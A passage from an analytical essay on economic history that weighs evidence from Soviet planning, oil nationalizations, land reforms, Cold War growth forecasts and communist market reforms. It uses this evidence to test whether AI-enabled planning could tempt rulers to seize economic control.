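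The financing reading seems stronger if Stalin's policies made the country richer. GDP per head rose by 80 per cent between 1928 and 1940, and agriculture's share of the labour force fell from 74 to 54 per cent. In *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013) measure how far various barriers kept labour and capital from their most productive uses, then model how people would have fared without Stalin's policies. They estimate that the policies caused a loss equivalent to 24 per cent of consumption from 1928 to 1940 and a gain of 16 per cent after 1941. For someone born in 1928, the net loss is 1 per cent, not counting repression. They answer the question in their title with a definite "no" in an article reposted by the blog Antidismal (2014).

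The economic historian Robert Allen is much more favourable to Soviet planning. In *Farm to Factory* (2003) he argues that consumption per head rose substantially during the 1930s, and that heavy investment and generous hiring by state firms made the economy grow faster than it probably would have under capitalism. Part of the disagreement is over what to compare, because consumption can rise over a decade and still be lower than under other policies. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on Cheremukhin and colleagues, takes a position between the two, arguing that planning broke up the monopolies of tsarist industry and that this largely made up for planning's own inefficiency.

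Allen does not extend this praise to collectivization. In his simulations, industry grows almost as fast without it if the state invests as heavily and leaves peasants free to farm and sell their crops. If he is right, the leaders could have built most of their factories without the collective farms, and the farms mainly added control. But the leaders didn't have his model, and many sincerely believed that industry depended on taking the peasants' grain.

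### Oil rulers in a hurry

Governments have nationalized oil about 60 times since 1900, which allows more comparison than collectivization, a single decision by one government. Rulers who nationalize oil face a similar trade-off between output and control, although this is not central planning, because state oil companies usually sell their oil on the world market.

*Power Grab* (2020), a book by the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi, distinguishes two kinds of nationalization. In some countries the state founds an oil company that collects royalties while foreign firms keep pumping. In others the state company runs the wells itself, which Mahdavi calls operational nationalization. In a post for the Institute for Sustainable Energy Policy, he explains why running the wells brings in more money. A private firm can leave if taxes are too high, and it can exaggerate its costs to hide profits,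 whereas the government can put pressure on its own company. But state companies tend to be less efficient and to extract less over time, so the total may shrink even as the government's share of it grows.

The ruler's choice therefore depends, as in Olson's theory, on how long he expects to last. In an invented example, foreign firms pay the treasury 10 a year indefinitely. If the state takes over the wells, it gets 18 a year for three years and then 7 a year, because it neglects maintenance and exploration. A ruler who expects five more years in office gets 68 by nationalizing and 50 by leaving the firms alone. One who expects twenty gets 173 by nationalizing and 200 by leaving them alone. The two choices bring in the same total over eleven years. In Mahdavi's theory, insecure rulers may foresee the later loss and still nationalize, because they need the money now to buy support. He told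 UC Santa Barbara's *Rigged States* that nationalizing is "a gamble" in which a leader gains money immediately but sacrifices future money, efficiency and investment.

Mahdavi's cases fit this reasonably well. A secure Saudi regime left its oil in private hands in 1949, while a weak Iranian one nationalized in 1951. The Shah of Iran agreed to new tax terms with the Western companies in 1971, learned soon after that the Arab states had won better ones, and seized control of operations in 1973. Mahdavi (2014) found that nationalization becomes much more likely once another country has nationalized and reduced the risk of foreign retaliation, which also suggests that rulers consider the costs.

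*NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival* (Mahdavi 2020) reports that, across countries, operational nationalization is associated with a larger state share of oil revenue and longer survival for leaders and regimes. In the formula for a ruler's gains, *t* rises and *r* falls. The finding about *r* is less certain, because a ruler able to defeat the oil companies may already have been more likely to stay in power.

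Reviewing the book in Bauerle Danzman, Weinthal and colleagues (2021), *Nationalizing Natural Resources*, John Duffield points out that Iraq nationalized under the fairly stable Ba'athist regime, not under the series of shaky governments before 1968. He also finds little evidence of what the Saudi and Iranian leaders were thinking. Sarah Bauerle Danzman suggests that companies may refuse to bargain with a leader who looks likely to fall. Such a leader would nationalize because he could not get a better contract, whatever his view of the long run. This objection is serious because a short horizon and a weak bargaining position would produce the same pattern.

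Even with that doubt, the oil record gives the claim about AI some support. In the example, the ruler who expects twenty years in office leaves the wells alone only because the state would run them badly. If the state could run them as well as the foreign firms and collect 10 a year from the fourth year on, he would gain by nationalizing too. The loss of efficiency can therefore be what stops secure rulers from nationalizing, even when it makes no difference to insecure ones.

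### The Venezuelan oil strike

Venezuela nationalized its oil in 1976 but let its state company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), run much like a private corporation. Hugo Chávez, elected president in 1998, wanted control of the company. In 2002 he appointed his own board and dismissed senior managers on live television. That December, much of the staff joined a general strike meant to force him out. Within weeks, output fell from around three million barrels a day to well below one million.

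Chávez stayed in office, and his government restarted production with loyal workers, retired staff and soldiers. By the spring of 2003 it had dismissed about 18,000 of the company's roughly 40,000 employees, including a large share of its engineers and geologists. Output rose again during 2003, but by most independent estimates it never returned to its pre-strike level. It then declined for more than a decade and collapsed after 2016. The economy shrank by 47.8 per cent between 2013 and 2018.

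The dismissals caused only part of this. The government also spent the company's income on social programmes instead of maintenance, the oil price fell sharply in 2014, and American sanctions later cut exports. But in the short run the dismissals did Chávez little harm. Oil prices climbed steeply in the years after the strike, so a smaller output brought in more money, and he remained in office until he died in 2013.

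Chávez certainly accepted some loss. He told the National Assembly in January 2004 that he had fired the managers to provoke a crisis he considered necessary. Once the strike began, the idle tankers also made the losses obvious. Nothing suggests that he expected the long decline, and he had little reason to look for it while oil prices were rising. The people he dismissed had just used the country's main source of income to try to remove him, so he was safer with a mediocre company under his control than a very productive one under theirs.

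### Taking land from rival elites

If rulers seize property to weaken their opponents, they should target the owners who threaten them most, even if others would be easier to rob. In *Coercive Distribution* (2018), Albertus, Fenner and Slater argue that many authoritarian regimes hand out land, jobs and benefits to strengthen their control. On this view, redistribution is a form of coercion that takes resources from rival elites and makes ordinary people dependent on the regime, and it need not be a concession to popular demand.

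Peru is the most detailed example. General Juan Velasco seized power in 1968, and over the next twelve years the military government expropriated about 15,000 properties covering 45 per cent of the country's farmland. Albertus examined all of them in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*. The government took land from the largest and most influential owners and gave it to the peasants who had worked on those estates, who could have organized resistance if left out. Landless labourers and indigenous communities, who were poorer, mostly got nothing. If the government had mainly feared an uprising of the poor, it would have concentrated on the areas where the danger of revolution had been greatest, but it did not.

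Expropriation also reassured Velasco's fellow officers. Landowners had long influenced the army's budget and training, and once Velasco had ruined them, he could no longer abandon the officers and rely on the landowners instead. The army doubled in size, and its funding more than quintupled. Velasco ruled for seven years and his successor, Francisco Morales Bermúdez, for five, when most Latin American autocrats lasted less than two years. But two rulers are a small sample, and Morales Bermúdez overthrew Velasco, so expropriating the landowners did not protect Velasco from his own allies.

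In Mexico, the inefficiency of land reform helped the ruling party. *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps* (Albertus, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues, 2016) examines the reform carried out by the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), using data on Mexican states from 1917 to 1992. The PRI gave peasants communal land with restricted property rights, which left them dependent on the government for their living. It distributed more land in election years and where rural unrest was a threat. Support for the party fell as the economy modernized, but more slowly in states that had received more land. The reform also substantially reduced long-term growth.

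The PRI might not have wanted a better method of planning. Its rural supporters were loyal partly because they were poor and had nowhere else to turn, and a reform that made them prosperous would have made them less dependent on the party. A ruler in this position gives up some output to keep his supporters loyal, and he might refuse a technology that recovered that output unless the government could also decide who received the extra income.

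### How much of the loss they foresaw

Nobody has counted how many rulers expected to lose output when they took control. Rulers seldom leave an honest forecast, and in public they usually justify an expropriation as good for the country, whatever they privately expect. From the record, we can at best ask which part of the loss each ruler could see.

Most of these rulers seem to have knowingly accepted an immediate, visible loss but misjudged a later or larger one. Stalin kept taking grain when he knew that people were starving, but he had begun with a plan for bigger harvests. Chávez deliberately provoked a crisis and probably did not foresee twenty years of falling output. Nationalization was supposed to raise the Shah's revenue, and at first it did. He did not anticipate that the oil companies would largely shut his oil out of the world market in 1976, and he fell three years later. Only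 Mexico's government, whose party kept the same restrictive system for decades, had ample time to see that the system was holding back growth and to change course.

Rulers who wrongly expected state control to work sometimes had reasonable grounds, because it had worked for others. Heller, Mahdavi and Schreuder (2014), in *Reforming National Oil Companies*, found that some state oil companies had contributed a great deal to national development, while others had become inefficient or sources of patronage.

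Whether a ruler accepted the loss of output or underestimated it matters for the claim about AI. A ruler who accepted the loss, as Stalin did in 1932, took control without waiting for better planning. A ruler who expected only a small loss might have held back if he had known its true size, and AI that removed the loss would make his optimism correct. The party majority that voted for the Five-Year Plan in 1929 had much in common with this second kind of ruler.

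## Whose wants did Soviet planning serve?

Soviet planning supplied armies much better than it supplied shops. In 1942, after losing a large part of its industry to the German invasion, the Soviet Union still built nearly twice as many combat aircraft as Germany and four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns. Ellman (2022), in *Russia as a great power*, attributes much of this to economic institutions that could not provide food without queues but were very effective at moving resources into defence.

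A ruler who cared mainly about tanks would not have considered the Soviet economy a failure. The efficiency penalty counts all lost output equally, so it may overstate what Soviet leaders thought they were giving up.

### How planners shared out a shortage

Soviet planners matched supply to demand with material balances. A material balance is an account for one product, in physical units such as tons, that sets the year's supply against the year's uses. According to Linz, in *Material Balances*, it balances on paper when

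production + stocks + imports = use by industry + use by households + exports.

Suppose planners expect 100 million tons of steel, with 90 million from new production, 4 million from stocks and 6 million from imports. They allot 25 million tons to arms, 35 million to machinery, 20 million to construction, 15 million to makers of consumer goods such as beds and saucepans, and 5 million to export. Then some furnaces fail, and production is only 80 million tons. In a shortage like this, Soviet planners cut supplies to the users they ranked lowest, typically those closest to the consumer, rather than letting the price of steel rise as a market would. If they protect everyone else, a 10% drop in the total supply cuts the steel for consumer goods by two-thirds, from 15 million tons to 5 million.

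*Soviet Economic Growth*, Ofer's survey of Western research, explains that planners set targets too high to leave any reserves in the plan, so they relied on low-priority industries as the reserve.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the Soviet type of system a shortage economy. A factory that overspent could expect the state to cover the loss, which he called a soft budget constraint, so managers had little reason to limit their orders. They also hoarded materials in case the next delivery failed, which made the shortages worse. Some economists have suspected that officials created shortages on purpose to collect bribes. Gregory and Harrison's survey of research in the Soviet archives, *Allocation under Dictatorship* (2005), finds no support for that. Soviet leaders probably did not want shortages, but they decided who would bear them.

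### The Politburo's ranking

Gosplan had much less say in these priorities than its reputation suggests. In the early 1930s its most comprehensive balances covered only 30 raw materials, eight sources of energy and four types of machinery. The Politburo, a party committee of about ten men, set the investment budget, the grain collections and the use of foreign currency, and it overrode plans whenever it liked. Early in 1933, during the famine, it rejected a plan for distributing vehicles that its own transport committee had approved, and gave 90 per cent of the vehicles to the agencies that controlled the farms.

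Officials at every level understood the rule of thumb that heavy industry and the military came first. Gregory and Harrison describe military shipbuilders who ignored orders from the highest state authority in 1935 because the orders interfered with military work.

Stalin nevertheless worried constantly about consumption. Workers' supplies were among the most frequent items on Politburo agendas, and he personally sent consumer goods to cities where productivity was falling. Gregory and Harrison argue that he was trying to maximize the surplus (output minus consumption) and knew that badly fed workers would slow down or rebel.

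In an invented example, workers who receive 60 units of goods work as hard as they can and produce 100, leaving a surplus of 40. If they receive 45, they work a little less hard and produce 90, leaving 45. If they receive 30, many stay away or strike, and output falls to 65, leaving 35. The ruler does best at 45, although both output and consumption would be higher at 60. He loses 5 units of surplus if he gives workers 15 too much, but he loses 10 and may face a revolt if he gives them 15 too little.

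This would explain why the Politburo cut investment in 1933 and 1937 when nothing obvious forced it to. The exact relation between pay and effort is a guess at what Stalin believed, but it fits his record better than the alternative Gregory and Harrison reject, that he had occasional humanitarian impulses.

### A customer who could refuse

The army's priority for steel did not guarantee it good weapons. A manager who had to meet a target for quantity could save effort by making worse goods. Civilian buyers usually had to accept them, but the army did not. Harrison and Markevich (2007) explain in *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator* that by 1940 the army had stationed more than 20,000 officers in its suppliers' factories. These officers tested the products, rejected bad ones and could halt production. In *Voenpriemka*, a chapter named after the Russian term for this system of military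 acceptance, Harrison and Simonov trace it to fierce conflicts between the army and industry in the 1930s.

Even so, plans for arms failed more often than civilian plans, and by wider margins. Factories also turned down military contracts. In 1938 the only maker of a lubricating device for artillery refused an order because it was rebuilding its workshop, and began selling the equipment it would have needed. So the Politburo's priorities were not carried out automatically. But missed targets meant different things in the two sectors, because officers could reject an arms factory's output, while civilian factories could count goods that nobody wanted toward their targets. Harrison and Markevich found that after insisting on quality, the officers often helped factories conceal shortfalls in quantity.

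### What each purpose received

Ofer's figures for about 1980 show how differently the Soviet Union and the West divided their output. The Western figure for defence is inferred from his finding that the Soviet defence burden was at least three times as heavy.

| Share of GNP | Soviet Union | Typical Western level |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption, including education and health care | 55% | 65–71% |
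| Fixed investment | 27–29% | about 20% |
| Defence | 15–17% | under 6% |

Consumption fell from 73 per cent of GNP in 1928 to 64 per cent in 1950, and later to 55 per cent. At constant prices, fixed investment rose from 14 per cent of GNP in 1950 to 33 per cent in 1980. At current prices its share looks steady after 1960, because investment goods became relatively cheaper.

The defence figures are the least certain, since the Soviet government kept its military spending secret. Western analysts estimated how many weapons it made, worked out what they would have cost in the United States, and converted the dollars into roubles. In 1973 the CIA nearly doubled its estimate of the rouble cost without much changing its estimate in dollars. Ofer estimates that the defence share rose from possibly less than 10 per cent in the late 1950s to about 13 per cent in 1970 and 15 to 17 per cent in the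 early 1980s. Including internal security and civil defence adds about 2 percentage points. In a declassified CIA analysis, the share is roughly constant from 1965. Much of the disagreement is probably about prices, because Ofer attributes a good part of the later rise to weapons becoming more expensive relative to other goods.

In the mid-1930s the defence budget took only about 5 to 7 percent of national income. For Stalin's last years, Ellman cites an estimate of about 25 percent, including security spending.

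Military spending as a share of GNP also doesn't show which goods the army took. According to the CIA, military procurement was at most 7 per cent of GNP but took more than 25 per cent of all machinery production. Civilian factories needed the same machines to modernize.

### Rockets and rooms

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, a year sooner than the Americans had expected. People in Soviet towns then had between 4 and 5 square metres of living space each, about half the state's own sanitary minimum, and many families lived in a single room. Food rationing had ended in December 1947, earlier than in Britain, but only after a famine, and food remained scarce and of poor quality. Soviet engineers launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first man into orbit in 1961. Yet by Ofer's figures, housing received less than a fifth of Soviet investment, compared with more than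 a quarter in Western Europe.

In 1976 Soviet GNP per head was about 45 per cent of the American level, but consumption per head was only just above a third. This comparison leaves out how many hours people spent in queues and who had to queue. Harrison (2017), in *The Soviet Economy, 1917-1991*, writes that money incomes were fairly equal but access to goods was not. People with important jobs, or with friends who had them, could get sausage without waiting.

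### Efficient at what?

A plan is efficient if no other use of the same resources would give the planner more of what he or she wants, whatever that is. In McAllester's version of Kantorovich's problem, the planner maximizes the value of what consumers buy. A planner who values only tanks, and counts bread as something that tank-makers need, could use the same mathematics to get a plan that is efficient for making tanks but that consumers would find terrible.

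Harrison therefore concludes that the Soviet economy failed on productivity and welfare but was a great success on national power, which he thinks its rulers cared about most. He cites an index of national capability on which the country rose from third place in 1913 to second after the Second World War, and overtook the United States around 1970.

This index is better evidence of power than of efficiency. It combines population, urban population, steel production, energy use, number of soldiers and military spending. A country that wasted steel and coal would score higher than one that made the same goods with less. Soviet arms factories had high rejection rates, which also suggests waste. The rulers got much of what they wanted, but a better-run system might have produced the same weapons and left more for everyone else.

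Exactly what the rulers wanted is also uncertain. Kontorovich and Wein (2009), in *What did the Soviet Rulers Maximise?*, argue that the main aim was military might, and that pursuing growth for its own sake would have been irrational. Gregory and Harrison think that Stalin put investment first unless war was close. These two aims are hard to tell apart, because investment in a tractor plant also created a factory that could later make tanks. Ofer would judge the system by GNP minus consumption, on which it did far better than on living standards. He adds that the leaders gave some weight to welfare, mainly because they had to, but also because they wanted socialism to look superior.

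### Consumers after Stalin

The years after Stalin's death in 1953 are the best evidence that Soviet rulers did not simply ignore consumers. Holzman (1982) thinks living standards were probably lower in 1940 than in 1928, but reports that household consumption per head grew by almost 5 per cent a year in the 1950s. Bond and Levine put the growth of consumption per head at 2.6 per cent a year from 1960 to 1982. The rise began from very low levels, as the encyclopedia article *Economic Growth, Soviet* stresses, but it was large for the people concerned. From the late 1950s the state built blocks of small flats on a vast scale, and tens of millions of people moved into them. The defence share also fell sharply for a few years.

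Fear of protest may explain some of this. On 1 June 1962, the government raised the price of meat and butter by roughly a quarter to a third. Managers at the locomotive works in Novocherkassk, in southern Russia, had recently cut piece rates too, and the workers went on strike. The next day thousands of people marched to the party's offices in the town, and soldiers opened fire, killing more than twenty. Courts later sentenced seven others to death, and the government concealed the massacre for decades.

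The Soviet government also left the state price of meat almost unchanged until 1991, paying farms ever larger subsidies to cover the difference. As wages rose, people could afford more meat at that price than the shops had, so they queued. The leaders had learned to fear angry consumers, but keeping the price down made the shortages worse.

### What the recovered output would buy

Such fears affect how much the efficiency penalty matters to a ruler. Suppose a market economy produces 100 units, and the ruler can take 20 of them in tax for the army. A command economy produces only 70, but the ruler can take everything above the minimum that keeps people working and stops them from protesting. The table shows what is left for the army if that minimum is low or high. The numbers are invented.

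| Minimum consumption | Market economy | Command economy, 30% penalty | Command economy, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| 60 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

A ruler who can hold consumption down to 40, as Stalin more or less could, gets a bigger army from a command economy than from a market, despite the penalty. He would centralize even without viable planning, though viable planning would double his army. If he can't push consumption below 60, the penalty keeps him from centralizing, so he leaves the market alone until planning improves and then takes over.

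Even if planning worked perfectly, a ruler who only wanted citizens to consume more would have no reason to switch to it, because both planning and the market would produce 100 units.

The figure of 20 for the market economy assumes peacetime. Harrison recalls Lange's remark that the Soviet system was really a "war economy" of the kind every society adopts in wartime. A ruler who needs a large army for only a few years may therefore not need a permanent command economy. For a ruler who wants a large army permanently, the penalty matters most if he also fears his own people. Khrushchev and Brezhnev were closer to this position than Stalin, but they inherited a command economy and did not have to decide whether to create one.

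Citizens might gain nothing from the improvement. In both rows of the table, removing the penalty recovers 30 units of output, and the ruler can spend all 30 on the army without reducing anyone's consumption below the minimum.

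## What did governments do when planning was widely expected to win?

In the 1950s and 1960s many economists and politicians, including firm opponents of communism, expected the Soviet economy to overtake the American one. If rulers held back from taking over their economies because they feared losing output, a widespread belief that planning worked should have weakened that fear. The Cold War is therefore the nearest thing to a historical test of the claim about AI, although rulers could believe in Soviet growth and still think planning had drawbacks.

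### When the Soviet Union was due to overtake

The earliest date was Khrushchev's. He said in November 1958 that by 1970, or even sooner, the Soviet Union would lead the world in both total output and output per head, and have the highest living standards. According to Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, a history published by the agency, CIA analysts thought his seven-year plan infeasible and doubted that it would close the gap with the United States even if it succeeded. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, nevertheless told Congress that the Soviets could meet most of the plan's goals outside farming, which they went on to miss badly.

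The American economist Paul Samuelson gave later dates in his best-selling textbook. In the 1961 edition, he put Soviet output at about half the American level and expected it to pull ahead between 1984 and 1997. According to Cafe Hayek (2006), the lowest Soviet growth rate in that edition's graph was higher than the highest American one. By the 1980 edition, he had moved the dates to 2002 and 2012, as Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) recounts.

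A country with half the output of its rival, growing *g* percentage points faster each year, catches up in about 69/*g* years. Samuelson's first dates for the Soviet Union to catch up were 23 and 36 years away, which implies that he expected it to grow 2 to 3 points faster. In 1980 his earliest date was still 22 years away, only one year less than in his forecast nineteen years before.

Campbell McConnell's rival textbook had the same problem. In 1963 it put Soviet output at half the American level and growing two to three times as fast, yet in 1990 it still put Soviet output at half. If American output had grown by 3 per cent a year and Soviet output by 6, the Soviet economy would have been larger by 1990.

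Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, attribute the optimism partly to an assumption of efficiency. Samuelson and McConnell used the production possibilities curve, which shows the most of one good that a country can make for each amount of another. They placed the Soviet Union on this curve, as if it wasted nothing, so its high investment implied fast growth. Two authors further to the left, Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, described Soviet institutions in more detail and avoided the mistake. In Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, the economist Bryan Caplan replies that left-wing bias still seems to him the better explanation, and that the comparison needs some openly right-wing authors. A handful of textbooks can't settle this, but Samuelson did stay confident after the evidence stopped supporting him, since his 1989 edition still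 said that "a socialist command economy can function and even thrive".

Forecasters did not have to think planning was efficient to expect it to win, however. Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* quotes and criticises Brad DeLong's defence of the forecasters, which reconstructs a more careful version of their reasoning. On this account, planned economies used labour and capital less efficiently, but the gap showed no strong tendency to widen, so a country that invested much more could still catch up. An economy that produces 30 per cent less than its rival but grows 3 percentage points faster each year will draw level in about twelve years. A ruler who expected this might have accepted a large loss of efficiency as temporary.

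The CIA's forecasts of Soviet growth were much more accurate than the textbooks'. In 1954 its economists projected growth of 4.2 or 5.2 per cent a year up to 1975, and the agency later measured it at 5.1. They also noticed the slowdown early. When they estimated that output had risen by only 2.5 per cent in 1963, President Johnson sent a delegation to brief West European governments. This comparison makes the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they were, because it uses the agency's own measurements. Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, thinks those measurements overstated Soviet growth by at least a couple of percentage points a year.

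G. Warren Nutter was the best-known dissenter. *Growth of Industrial Production in the Soviet Union* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) estimated that Soviet industry in 1955 produced 20 to 23 per cent as much as American industry, while the usual Western estimate was 33 per cent. Soviet industry had grown faster than American industry in percentage terms since 1928, but from such a low base that the absolute gap in output had roughly doubled.

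They also compared the two countries at similar stages of development. American industry in 1875 was about as large as Soviet industry in 1913 or 1928. It then grew by 5.1 per cent a year over 42 years, against 4.1 per cent for Russia and the Soviet Union from 1913 to 1955. But counting from 1928, Soviet industry grew by 6.5 per cent a year, against 5.5 per cent for American industry over the comparable period. The starting year matters because Russian industrial output fell by 80 per cent between 1913 and 1920, before planning began. Nutter expected further Soviet gains and warned only that they need not lead to the Soviet Union overtaking the United States, which it never did.

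### The growth that happened

Soviet growth slowed in every decade after the 1950s, by every estimate. The table uses figures from Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, with his shorter periods averaged into decades. Grigorii Khanin was a Soviet economist who recalculated his government's statistics. His series and the official one leave out many services that the CIA's series includes.

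| Period | Official growth, % a year | Khanin | CIA | Soviet GDP per head at end of period, % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 35 |
| 1960–70 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 37 |
| 1970–80 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 35 |
| 1980–87 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 33 |

Soviet GDP per head was 20 per cent of the American level in 1929 and 26 per cent in 1948, so for decades the Soviet Union was catching up. The ratio then stayed flat from the 1960s and fell to 22 per cent in 1992, after the Soviet collapse.

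Official growth rates imply that Soviet output was nearly eleven times as large in 1987 as in 1950, while Khanin's and the CIA's both imply that it was about four times as large. Planners judged Soviet managers by figures the managers themselves reported, and no independent source could check those figures. Ordinary exaggeration does not explain the difference in growth, because a factory that overstates its output by 10 per cent every year still reports the right growth rate. Hidden inflation distorts growth rates more. Managers introduced "new" products at higher prices, and if the statisticians counted the higher price as extra output, the error accumulated from year to year.

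Comparing the two economies at a single date is harder still, even with honest data, because the result depends on which country's prices you use. Suppose the United States makes 100 lathes and 100 cars, and the Soviet Union makes 80 lathes and 10 cars. If a car costs as much as a lathe, as in America, Soviet output is 45 per cent of American output. If a car costs four times as much as a lathe, as in the Soviet Union, it is 24 per cent. Countries tend to make more of what is cheap for them, so each economy looks larger when measured at the other's prices.

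The CIA's figures for 1955 show the same effect. Soviet output was 53 per cent of American output in dollars and 27 per cent in roubles, and the agency usually published an average of the two, which was 38 per cent. Samuelson's "half" was close to the dollar figure. If he had started from 38 per cent and kept the same growth rates, his projected dates for Soviet output to overtake American output would have been about 1993 and 2011.

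Critics thought even the averages were too high because they allowed too little for poor quality. Noren doubts that realistic corrections would lower a ratio of 50 per cent to below 40, while Wolf puts the true figure at no more than 30. Estimates of Soviet income per head in the 1980s ranged from 12 to 57 per cent of the American level. None of these estimates shows the Soviet Union close to overtaking the United States. Harrison points out that economists disagreed much less about growth, which the forecasts depended on.

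### Why it slowed down

The forecasters projected growth that came largely from adding capital and labour. In a common formula for production, 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.75 per cent, and 1 per cent more capital raises it by 0.25 per cent. If an economy's labour force grows by 2 per cent a year, its capital by 8 per cent and its efficiency by 1.5 per cent, its output grows by 5 per cent. If the supply of new workers then runs out and efficiency improves by only 0.5 per cent a year, capital would have to grow by 18 per cent a year to keep output growing at 5 per cent. The Soviet Union had added industrial workers by moving peasants into factories, and by the 1960s it was running short of peasants to move.

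Part of the rapid growth was also recovery from the war. Harrison adopts the Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy's argument that economies damaged by war grow unusually fast until they return to their earlier path, which the Soviet Union did only in the 1970s. If so, the growth of the 1950s was bound to end whatever the planners did, and both Samuelson and the Soviet leaders mistook it for a permanent trend.

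It is less clear how much of the slowdown came from capital itself. Easterly and Fischer's *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995) found that falling returns to capital could account for all of it from 1950 to 1987, because machines were poor substitutes for the missing workers. Growth in efficiency did not slow in their estimates. But Beare's *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* found an error in their calculations that changes the results substantially, and Harrison thinks their explanation implies implausible returns on capital in the earlier years.

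High investment did not always end this way. Between 1960 and 1973 Japan invested 32 per cent of its output, less than the Soviet Union's 39 per cent, and its GDP per head rose from 30 to 61 per cent of the American level. The forecasters were wrong about the Soviet Union, but they had reason to think that a poor country could grow rich through heavy investment.

### The governments that published plans

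The Western governments that feared being overtaken by the Soviet Union did not copy its system. The United States looked for weaknesses in Soviet industry that an embargo could exploit, and competed with Soviet aid abroad. France had adopted a national plan in 1946, and Britain published one in 1965, but both were indicative plans, which set out targets and forecasts but leave private firms to decide what to make. The government may steer its own spending and credit towards the targets.

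Newly independent governments went further than France but not nearly as far as the Soviet Union. India's second five-year plan, which began in 1956, put public money into steel and machinery. Its theory resembled a Soviet model of the 1920s, in which a country grows faster later if it first builds machines that make machines. The government reserved 17 industries for future state development and required private firms in many others to obtain licences. But it let private owners keep their existing steelworks, and most farms, shops and factories stayed private. In 1959 the ruling Congress party endorsed joint cooperative farming, but landowners and state politicians resisted, and little joint farming followed.

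In Egypt, Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalized the banks, the insurance companies and most large industry in 1961, a year into the country's first five-year plan. Most farmland remained in private hands, though the government limited how much anyone could own. When Syria left its union with Egypt that September, Nasser blamed reactionaries and seized the property of hundreds of wealthy families. The seizures seem to have come more from fear of rivals than from faith in planning. He was also keeping Egyptian communists in prison.

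Kwame Nkrumah's government in Ghana launched a seven-year plan in 1964 and set up state factories and farms. Smallholders still grew the cocoa that earned most of the country's foreign currency, but they had to sell it to the state. The largest project of the period, a dam on the Volta, depended on Western loans and on an American aluminium company to buy the power. Army and police officers overthrew Nkrumah in 1966, so he had little time to show how far he meant to extend state control of the economy.

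Full command economies appeared mostly where communist parties held power, as in Eastern Europe, China, North Korea and North Vietnam. These parties had come to power through war, revolution or Soviet occupation, and they would probably have nationalized industry whatever the growth statistics showed. Cuba and Burma were partial exceptions. Fidel Castro took over most of Cuba's large firms in 1960, before he declared his revolution socialist. In Burma, the army officers who seized power in 1962 nationalized most trade and industry while fighting a communist insurgency, but peasants went on working their own plots.

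This pattern counts against the claim that the penalty held rulers back. Faith in planning encouraged many of them to build state industries and ration credit, but rarely to take over farms and shops. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because rulers could believe in Soviet growth and still expect state farms to fail. India's planners could copy the Soviet investment programme, the part they admired, without issuing orders to every shopkeeper. A communist party also gave a ruler thousands of disciplined officials to run the economy, as well as a doctrine that required state control. Rulers without such a party may have lacked the means to command an economy, and AI might supply some of those means.

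Foreign aid makes it even harder to tell what governments believed, because a plan could attract money from the Soviet Union or the West. By 1961, according to Noren, the Soviet Union had gained influence in the economies of Egypt, India, Afghanistan, Indonesia and Cuba. A 1966 CIA review concluded that demand for Soviet aid came partly from governments whose development plans were too ambitious for them to finance alone, and that the Soviets had backed the nationalization of Western property. India built three large steelworks in these years, one with Soviet help, one with West German help and one with British help. From 1961 the United States asked Latin American governments to draw up national development plans as part of an aid programme it had designed to keep communism out.

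Timing is another reason to doubt that the growth forecasts drove state control. Indira Gandhi nationalized India's largest private banks in 1969 and its coal mines in the early 1970s, several years after the CIA had announced the Soviet slowdown. In 1969 she was fighting the old leaders of her own party, and taking over the banks was popular with voters, a political gain that did not depend on when Soviet output would overtake America's.

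## Why did communist governments turn to markets?

If the efficiency penalty keeps rulers from taking economic control, it should also push rulers who already have control to give some of it up. The communist governments of Hungary, China, Vietnam and the Soviet Union all did so between 1968 and 1991. Cuba and North Korea gave up much less, although both were in far deeper slumps in the 1990s than any of the other four were when they began to reform.

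### Hungary drops its targets

In January 1968 the Hungarian government stopped setting output targets for most state firms. Under the reform, called the New Economic Mechanism, managers decided what to make, bought materials from one another and kept part of the profit. The state let some prices move and fixed others. It still owned the firms, appointed their managers and controlled most large investments. David Granick wrote in *The Hungarian Economic Reform* that the change essentially ended central physical planning of enterprises.

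János Kádár, Hungary's party leader, owed his position to the Soviet troops who crushed the 1956 uprising, and he had good reason to keep consumers content. Growth in the 1960s was unimpressive and tensions were rising, according to *Managing Communist Enterprises*, a study of communist management in Central Europe, but Hungary was not in crisis.

Hungary's large state firms opposed the reform. Country Studies, an American reference series, reports that their income fell and that smaller firms competed with them for materials and labour. Workers in outdated industries resented the higher pay in modern ones, and Soviet leaders worried about "petit bourgeois tendencies". In November 1972 the party returned fifty large firms, which made about half of the country's industrial output, to direct ministry supervision and gave them special subsidies.

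The reform had done the economy some good, so poor results do not explain this retreat. *Economic Review of Eastern Countries*, a NATO review from the early 1970s, found that Hungarian growth had sped up slightly and farm output had risen strongly, although industry was growing more slowly than before. But the reform had hurt firms with influence in the party. The government resumed the reform in 1979, when foreign debts were mounting. The party stayed in power until Moscow stopped supporting it in 1989, and lost a free election the next year.

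### Chinese farmers divide the land

Chinese collective farms shared out the harvest among their members. In a team of thirty households that shared equally, a household that grew 30 extra kilos of grain kept only one of them. In late 1978 eighteen households in Xiaogang, a village in the eastern province of Anhui, secretly divided their team's land. Each household would deliver a fixed quota and keep the rest. Wan Li, the provincial party secretary, protected such experiments. The national leadership still opposed household farming that December, allowed it in poor areas in 1980, and accepted it everywhere within about three years. The grain harvest rose by a third between 1978 and 1984, partly because the state also paid higher prices.

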